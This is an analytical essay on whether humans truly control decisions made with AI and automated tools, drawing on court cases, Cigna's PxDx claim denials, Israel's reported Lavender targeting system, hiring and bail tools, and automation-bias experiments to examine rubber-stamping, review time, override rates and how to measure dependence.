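A recent US case shows that courts don't always need to ask who had real authority. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI. American judges have broad immunity from civil lawsuits, but Phillips argued that it didn't apply because an order made without human judgment was not a judicial act, and because complete delegation put the ruling outside the judge's jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't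 be sued* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking, among other things, whether it is a normal part of a judge's job and whether it concerned a case before that judge. These tests concern formal authority, and a judge who issues a ruling in a pending case meets them regardless of who or what wrote it.

Navarro did not determine whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law allows it, so the case doesn't show that a judge may delegate a ruling. It also doesn't conflict with *Lavender*, because the gravel company asked a court to set aside a decision, while Phillips wanted to hold the judge personally liable. A legal system can protect a judge from lawsuits and still let a higher court overturn the ruling.

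In Albania the case is reversed, and a machine has the title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and said it would help make tenders free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person despite the title.

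Diella's title is equally uninformative about real authority. The AI system controls almost nothing if officials evaluate the bids themselves and publish the results under Diella's name, but it may control most of the contracts if they sign whatever it produces. Whoever writes the scoring criteria or can change the software may have more influence than either the officials or the system. Human oversight therefore matters more here than the title "minister", but the government did not explain at the time of the announcement what oversight there would be.

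### Choosing to defer

One could object that much of this misdescribes people who defer on purpose. Suppose the lender's head of credit has tested the model, knows that officers accept its recommendations unread, is happy with the results, and could end the practice with one email. A person has then decided how the lender will handle its loans. Similarly, patients often follow a doctor's advice without checking it, and few would say they have lost control of their medical care.

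This is a serious objection, and an English appeal court has accepted something close to it. The Audit Commission, a public watchdog, used to rate local councils. In 2004 the London borough of Ealing scored well enough for a "good" rating, but a separate inspectorate had given its social care zero stars, which under the commission's rules capped the council at "weak". Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, report that Ealing won in the High Court on the principle that a public body must normally apply its own mind and can't simply do what another body wants, for which they cite *Lavender*. According to Community Care, the judge called the downgrade "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision".

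The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling three months later. According to *Curtain falls on Ealing review* (Cirell and Bennett, 2005), the court reasoned that the commission must have known how the inspectorate weighted its scores and been content with the weightings, and had therefore adopted them as its own. On this view, the commission had exercised its judgement in advance, for all councils at once. The head of credit could make the same argument about the model.

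Cirell and Bennett, one of whom had advised Ealing, were unconvinced. They point out that the commission had never claimed to have adopted the weightings. They also mention evidence, which the court did not address, that the chief inspector had final discretion over each council's stars. This second complaint matters for AI because it is harder to adopt in advance whatever another person will think best than to adopt a published scoring method knowing what is in it. A language model whose vendor updates it every few months is closer to the inspector than to the published method. If the head of credit tested the spring version and the officers now accept outputs from the autumn version, nobody at the lender has chosen to rely on the version they are using.

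An official who is free to stop deferring to someone else can still be found to have handed over the decision. The Minister of Housing could presumably have dropped the policy of deferring to the Minister of Agriculture at any time, but still lost in *Lavender*. Singapore's Court of Appeal was more lenient in *Registrar of Vehicles v Komoco Motors* (2008), where an official calculated fees from the customs service's valuations of imported cars, a practice more than 40 years old. The court held that the official could treat those valuations as correct until someone showed otherwise. But it also found that the official had wanted to find out whether there was a good reason to depart from them. The housing minister's policy ruled out acting on such a reason unless the Minister of Agriculture agreed.

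Controlling the policy is different from controlling individual cases. Suppose that the head of credit has someone carefully reread 20 of each week's 1,000 files, and that the model makes a serious mistake in 5% of files. If the reader recognises every such mistake in the sample, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. The head of credit will soon know that the model has a problem and can withdraw it, but until then the model's output settles the other 980 applications each week. A person controls the policy, while the AI system has real authority over nearly all the cases. The objection is therefore right about the policy, but that does little for an applicant whose file was not in the sample, and it doesn't satisfy a law that requires a person to decide each case.

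A power to revoke can still be a form of control even if nobody uses it. If the weekly sample never turns up a serious mistake, the head of credit has no reason to withdraw the model, and leaving it in place is a sensible use of the power. Aghion and Tirole similarly describe a superior who deliberately leaves minor matters to subordinates but intervenes in important ones, and they say that this is "different from rubber-stamping". Such a superior still has to know which matters are important. If nobody reads the sample, the head of credit can't know when to send the email, and the power is only formal.

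The power to intervene is also worth less when using it is expensive. Aghion and Tirole consider arrangements in which the agent acts first and the principal can then reverse the action at a cost. The principal reverses only the mistakes that cost more than the reversal. If reopening a case costs a lender £400, its managers have a reason to leave any £300 mistake alone, even when they know about it.

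The reply is strongest when people can no longer do without the system. After five years, for example, the lender may no longer employ anyone who can assess a tax return. The head of credit may still have the right to switch the model off, but doing so would stop lending. An uninformed principal with no way to become informed compares the agent's proposal with doing nothing. At the start, the head of credit accepted a model with a congruence of 0.7 when trained staff were still an alternative. Now the head of credit would keep even a model with a congruence of 0.1, because it would still be better than no lending.

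## Rubber-stamping and the depth of review

A lender whose staff can no longer assess a tax return may still ask an officer to click "accept" on every file. Anyone can see the click, but whether it counts as a review depends on what the officer could have found in the file and what would have happened if they had found a problem.

Whether an act is rubber-stamping depends on whether an examination could have led to a different act, not on speed, effort or results. An officer who approves a good loan without reading the recommendation has rubber-stamped it, because the officer would have approved a bad recommendation too. The housing minister who had promised to follow a colleague's objections would have been rubber-stamping them even after spending a week on the file.

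But quick agreement can be competent. An officer with twenty years' experience may need only fifteen seconds to see that the payslips match the stated income and the debts are small. This check counts as a review if the officer would have stopped at a payslip showing half the stated income.

A review can also check for one kind of mistake and not another. An officer who checks only the applicant's name and the loan amount will catch a loan made out to the wrong person but not a misread tax return. A lender that claims its officers review the model's recommendations should therefore be able to name the mistakes the officers would catch.

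### What a review needs

*Review depth* is how far a reviewer examines the evidence behind a case, beyond reading the output. It depends on the reviewer's time, access to primary evidence such as a tax return, and competence to understand that evidence. Whether the examination can then change the act depends on the reviewer's power to disagree and the consequences of disagreeing. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, so extra time with a tax return doesn't help an officer who can't understand it.

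Regulators look for similar things. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report, the UK Information Commissioner's Office asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

Reviewers who have the power to override a system may still not do so. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), some feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on specialised data, and others fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that turns out to be right. That fear is reasonable, because often an officer who accepts a bad recommendation can partly blame the model, its vendor and the manager who bought it, but one who rejects a good recommendation bears the blame alone.

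Sometimes reviewers have no power to change how an algorithm is used. The EDPS paper gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### The ceiling on time per case

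Time is the easiest of these conditions to check from outside. Suppose ten reviewers each work seven hours a day. Together they have 10 × 7 × 3,600 = 252,000 seconds. If the AI system produces 12,000 outputs a day and the reviewers approve them all, they have an average of 21 seconds for each. The real figure must be lower, because reviewers also take breaks, attend meetings and wait for pages to load.

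This calculation can refute a claim of careful review without anyone watching the reviewers. If reading a file properly takes at least five minutes, the team can read at most 840 files a day, or 7% of the total. A manager who says the team reads every file is wrong about at least 11,160 of them. An inspector could get the number of outputs from the model's logs, but would need staffing records for the rest of the calculation.

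However, a high ceiling on review time does not show that the reviewers spend that time reviewing. With 100 outputs a day, the same team would have 42 minutes for each and could spend all of it on something else. The ceiling is also an average, so the reviewers could give 11,000 outputs one second each and have about four minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. That might be sensible if they can tell which 1,000 need attention, but they could not honestly claim to have examined the other 11,000.

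Under this ceiling, if accepting an output takes one click but rejecting it requires ten minutes of written explanation, one rejection uses up the time for about 28 other cases. This gives a reviewer with a daily target a reason to accept.

### Insurance claims

Many US states require a health insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which compares the codes on a claim with a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as grounds for each test or treatment. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one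 former doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

According to a company scorecard that ProPublica obtained, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over forty eight-hour working days, that doctor had at most 9.5 seconds per claim on average, even with no other duties. Nobody can read a medical record and apply a coverage policy to it in that time.

Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It described PxDx as simple code matching, with no AI or algorithms, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, or appeal. Cigna also said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it gave no figure of its own for how long those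 reviews take.

Most of this reply concerns the harm that PxDx can do, which may well be smaller than the headlines implied. The 94% figure isn't relevant to the question of review, because the complaint is about the other 6%. It also doesn't matter much whether PxDx counts as AI, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a lookup table's output as easily as a language model's.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it differently, telling ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims and that making doctors do so would mean hiring many more of them. The figures support his point about cost. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, reports that in early 2022 Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a doctor to handle a request for advance approval of treatment. At that pace, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours, compared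 with 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Some of the doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed the record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. A real examination could therefore have changed the original decision, although the first appeal shows that a reviewer can also look at a case individually and get it wrong.

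Patients sued Cigna in 2023. *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), by the insurance broker NFP, explains that the patients' health plans required a medical director to review questions of medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret the plans as allowing PxDx. In March 2025, a federal court in California found that interpretation an abuse of discretion and let part of the case proceed on the facts the patients had alleged. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In August 2026, the *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026) asked for more time while the two sides were still gathering evidence, so the court had not yet established how the doctors worked.

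### Military targets

The facts are more disputed in the case of Lavender, an Israeli military system unrelated to the English planning case of the same name. In an investigation excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the army had used AI to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. Early in the war, officers could reportedly adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

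If that account is accurate, a reviewer could tell in twenty seconds that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that it had marked a man who had nothing to do with Hamas, which was a much more important mistake to catch.

The IDF rejects the account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

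The last point doesn't contradict Abraham's sources, because officers can skip an examination that a directive requires, just as the lender's manual makes branch B's officer the decision-maker on paper. The denial that the system identifies people does contradict them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them. Even that access might show only what the software produced. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit, and checking it would require evidence about the officers.

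The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said human review of every AI-generated target there was "not feasible at all". The scholars Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), argue that such systems, as described in the reports, exist to increase the number of targets rather than to refine the choice of them. If so, shallow review is almost unavoidable, because the same staff would have less time for each target.

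### Job applications

The recruiters in the ICO report examined some cases properly. Most employers told the ICO that their automated tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, even though the manager clicked the button and could have opened every candidate's answers.

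The same manager can therefore review one application and rubber-stamp the next, and the average review time will hide the difference. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 40 green candidates and three seconds on each of 360 red ones, the average is just over a minute per application. That would look respectable beside Cigna's 1.2 seconds, even though the manager spent only three seconds on nine out of ten applications.

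Employers also tend not to notice their mistake. A manager who hires a weak candidate rated green will find out within months, but a strong candidate rated red goes to work somewhere else, where the manager doesn't see how well they do. Some employers no longer have a person click to confirm rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

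Psychologists and managers helped to configure the scoring, but the ICO doesn't count this as human involvement in a particular decision, because it happens long before any candidate applies. The ICO's position is stricter than the appeal court's approach to the Audit Commission's ratings, although the two bodies were applying different laws.

### Experiments with wrong advice

None of these cases shows how reviewers would treat a wrong output if they had enough time and all the evidence. Experiments can show this, because the researchers decide which outputs are wrong. They study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

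Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and it was familiar in medicine well before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

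In a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

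That is a very large effect, but the AI product didn't exist, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from a machine. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and radiologists might learn to distrust a real product with that error rate after months of use.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI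 Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Across all six cases, the doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three cases with errors, the flawed advice lowered scores in those cases by an average of about 23 points. The trial was small, and it had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

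Shaw and Nave (2026) did include such a comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, they gave a total of 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a confident explanation.

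In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident overall than the people without it (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

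The 80% figure somewhat overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. The score comparison in the table avoids this problem.

| Participants | Score with correct advice | Score without AI | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | Not tested | 19.8% |
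| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | Not tested | 45.5% |
| Doctors in Pakistan | 84.9% | Not tested | 73.3% (advice wrong in half the cases) |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 71.0% | 45.8% | 31.5% |

Puzzle-solvers were about 14 percentage points less likely to answer correctly with wrong advice than with no AI. Accuracy was 39.5 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and this difference directly measures dependence on the AI because participants received one or the other at random. The difference was this large even though the figures include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

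Evidence from ordinary work is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who had none. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart, which is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot wholesale. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

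### What reduces the effect

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious.

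It isn't clear whether the money or the feedback helped more, because participants received both. Many offices would find it difficult to provide similar feedback. A lender, for example, learns that a loan was a mistake only after the borrower stops paying, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

More time may help less than expected. In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had as long as they liked. The time limit lowered scores, with and without AI. But people with unlimited time still followed about 75% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 72% for people under the limit. Those with unlimited time could have checked the chatbot's advice, but often didn't.

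Expertise gives some protection, as the mammography results suggest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Access to primary evidence is therefore especially important, since a reviewer with the tax return open can quickly check the recommendation against it. Explanations from the AI system are less dependable because, according to the same review, they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to automation bias after training in AI, though without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can tell how much the training helped.

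### When deferring improves the results

A manager could conclude from this that reviewers should override the model less often. If the model is usually right and people are often wrong, each extra override risks replacing a good recommendation with a bad one.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses, provides evidence for this view. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and those with the model scored 76% against 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors would apparently have done better on these cases by deferring to it more.

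Shaw and Nave's own figures also support the manager. They write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of puzzles on average, weighting correct and wrong advice equally, while people without it solved 46%. Given those results, the chatbot would have needed to be right only 36% of the time for its users to do no worse than people without it. But the benefit depended on how well people did alone. With payment and feedback, participants solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot and 63% with it.

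Deferring to a system can improve results, sometimes a great deal, and accuracy can be a good reason to give a system control. But accuracy isn't evidence that a person still has control. Suppose branch B replaces a model that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time, and the officer accepts every output from both. The loans get much better, but the model's output determines every decision both before and after the change. An officer who read each file and often overrode the better model would keep real authority but probably make worse loans.

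Accuracy is also measured against a standard that somebody has to choose. PxDx may have matched the codes on van Terheyden's claim perfectly, but the outside doctor disagreed with the result because the test was useful for this patient, which nobody could tell from the codes alone. Likewise, a credit model can predict defaults very well, but somebody still has to decide how many good applicants a lender should turn away to avoid one bad loan.

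An organisation that gets better results when staff defer to the tool can say so openly. The ICO allows employers to let a tool reject candidates, provided they apply the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. A lender that made the same choice could have its officers read a sample of files or handle appeals instead of clicking "accept".

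## Override rates and why agreement does not show deference

A lender that keeps the "accept" button will probably want some proof that officers use their own judgment when they press it. The easiest figure to produce is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. The rate alone doesn't establish that officers think for themselves, as a manager might argue if it is above zero, or that the model makes the decisions, as a critic might argue if it is close to zero.

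### The same rate in both branches

Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of the week's 1,000 files. Branch A's officer finds all 20 and reverses them. Head office has complained that nobody at branch B ever disagrees with the model, so the officer there now rejects 2% of recommendations at random, still without opening a file. Both branches report an override rate of 2%.

Branch A ends the week with no mistakes. On average, branch B's random rejections correct 0.4 of the model's 20 mistakes and spoil 19.6 good recommendations. That leaves about 39 mistakes, nearly twice as many as if the officer had gone on accepting everything.

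The override rate is still useful to someone who also knows how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on 5% of files and reviewers change 1% of its outputs, they corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes. Without the error rate, the same 1% could mean they caught every mistake or none.

Agreement is also ambiguous. Branch A's officer agrees with the model 98% of the time because the model is right 98% of the time. Deference means agreeing *because of* the output, so detecting it requires finding out what the officer would have done if the output had been different.

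### Measuring dependence

Suppose 50 applications that deserve approval each get a false "refuse" recommendation. These mistakes are harder to spot than the earlier 20, so branch A's officer misses five and wrongly refuses those applicants. Branch B's officer, who rejects one recommendation in 50, wrongly refuses 49.

For these files, the measure from the causal test is:

dependence = P(refuse | output set to "refuse") − P(refuse | output set to "approve")

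"Set to" means someone chooses the output regardless of the applicant's merits. For branch A, the first term is 5/50, or 0.10. The second is about zero, because a careful officer has no reason to refuse a good application that the model's output also supports, so branch A's dependence is about 0.10. For branch B, the terms are 0.98 and 0.02, so its dependence is 0.96.

The lender can't get this number from its ordinary records, because the model returned only one output for each file. The records show that the lender refused an applicant after the model returned "refuse", but not what the lender would have done with the same applicant after "approve".

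Comparing different applicants instead makes the two branches look almost identical, because most applicants marked "refuse" are poor risks whom a careful officer would have refused anyway. Suppose the model's 20 original mistakes include ten of its 300 refusals and ten of its 700 approvals. Branch A then refuses 290 of the 300 applicants marked "refuse" and 10 of the 700 marked "approve", a gap of 0.95 in refusal rates. Branch B's gap is 0.96.

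| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mistakes left after review, per 1,000 files | 0 | About 39 |
| Gap between "refuse" and "approve" files in ordinary records | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Dependence, for applications that deserve approval | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Dependence also varies with the files and the model's mistakes. An officer might resist a false "refuse" for a nurse with a steady salary, yet follow one for a self-employed plumber with complicated accounts. Anyone reporting a figure for dependence should therefore describe the cases behind it. The figure also does not show why the officer followed the model, which could be because of well-founded trust, hurry or fear of blame.

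### Override rates in practice

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. Counsellors could change a person's profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once.

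Some of these counsellors did defer. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment. Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview had 24 questions and lasted 5.2 minutes. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change.

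But counsellors also had a good deal of influence that the low override rate does not measure. The program filled in eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the rest from fixed lists. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Other people gave conditional answers, such as being willing to work abroad but only for good pay, and the counsellor had to decide quickly whether that counted as a yes.

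A counsellor who chose the answers influenced the profile before the program calculated it. If the profile then looked right, the counsellor had no reason to override it. The program's log would contain the ticked boxes and the profile, but not the conversation behind them. An override rate of 0.58% is therefore compatible with a counsellor who accepted whatever the computer produced, and with one who had largely determined the profile by choosing the answers.

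Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer more of it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) cites officials as saying that police accept its risk scores about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study.

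In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the auditing group Eticas concludes from this figure that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but 95% agreement doesn't establish it, because officers who assessed every woman independently would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

VioGén's scores miss many women in danger. According to The Star, about 8% of the women it rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those it rated at low risk. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the victims had received one of those two ratings. These figures are evidence about the system, but to assess the officers we would need to know how often the evidence they had suggested a higher risk, and whether they raised the score in those cases.

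Drug-safety alerts have the opposite pattern. Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for example, two drugs may interact badly, and the doctor can override the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can rise above 90%. Such frequent disagreement doesn't prove careful review. According to the same study, so many false alarms can make overriding a habit, and clinicians then miss the alerts that matter.

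*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at whether such overrides were justified. It covered 24,849 drug interaction warnings issued from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, even though the alert system already left out many unimportant warnings. The researchers then checked eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. Thirty-four of the other 158 put patients at increased risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

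Even in the 338 appropriate overrides, doctors may not have considered the alerts. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right whenever the alert was unnecessary. That doctor's dependence on the software is zero, because the prescriptions would be the same without the alerts. Low dependence therefore shows that the software doesn't control what the doctor does, but it doesn't show that the doctor considered the software's output.

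### Varying what a judge sees

Some of the best evidence about dependence comes from bail hearings. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran a field experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores for people awaiting trial. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers gave a judge the scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases and withheld them in the others, so they could compare the judge's decisions in similar cases.

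Random selection solves the problem with the lender's records. The two groups should contain similar defendants, so a systematic difference in the judge's decisions must come from the information. In the experiment, the information had little overall effect on those decisions.

A follow-up analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), also compares the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations in cases where the judge never saw them. In 54.1% of those cases, the judge chose a signature bond and the formula had recommended one too. An auditor who knew only that the decision matched the recommendation could have wrongly concluded that the formula influenced the judge. In another 20.7%, the judge chose a signature bond although the formula had recommended cash bail.

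The experiment doesn't measure dependence exactly as defined above, because it compares seeing a recommendation with seeing none, rather than with seeing the opposite one. Also, one judge's behaviour doesn't show how others would respond.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found a much larger effect in Kentucky. Until June 2011, judges there saw a defendant's risk score without any recommendation. After that, the score came with a recommendation of lenient bail if it was below the cut-off between moderate and high risk, and with no recommendation if it was above. A score of 13 points counted as moderate and 14 as high, so two very similar defendants could fall on opposite sides of the cut-off (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*).

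Albright could therefore compare how decisions changed on each side of the cut-off when the recommendations began. For cases near the cut-off, the lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Judges already had the risk scores, so the recommendation told them little or nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could share the blame for a release that the state had recommended.

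An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built around risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. This is compatible with Albright's findings, because Albright measured bail decisions near a cut-off and the brief looked at incarceration overall. The brief also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Some of that variation could reflect differences in their cases, but it is what one would expect if some courtrooms resembled branch A and others branch B.

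The same judge's dependence on recommendations can also change over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal soon after. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. An inspector who measured these judges' dependence in the month before an election would have overestimated it for most of the year.

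Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied a child-welfare hotline whose staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a glitch caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after its introduction, but staff were less likely to follow scores that the glitch had distorted. The tool influenced them, but they could apparently recognise some of its mistakes, presumably because they had other information about the family.

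Some reviewers use their discretion less well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. These results resemble branch B's random rejections, although the judges may have thought hard about every case.

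An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) found that people tended to make smaller adjustments to recommendations with larger errors. Giving people oversight made them more willing to use the automated recommendations, but it could make the final decisions less accurate. A firm that counted adjustments would see active reviewers and might not notice that the largest errors were being corrected least.

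### How procedure changes dependence

Office rules can change how much people depend on an AI system even when its outputs stay the same, so a firm can't rely on a single measurement of that dependence. Yasseri and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends how to allocate work. In one office, a manager decides whether to adopt each recommendation. In another, the same recommendations are default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The system has more influence in the second office, although its abilities are the same in both.

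The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases system, or IPIC, recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about it after a year of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations on the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportations. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

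Officials also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, so they have less time to correct a hasty acceptance than to change their minds in the system's favour. Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials towards acceptance, especially when they have targets and backlogs. In August 2025 it complained to the data protection regulator about IPIC and a second tool, as its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* explains.

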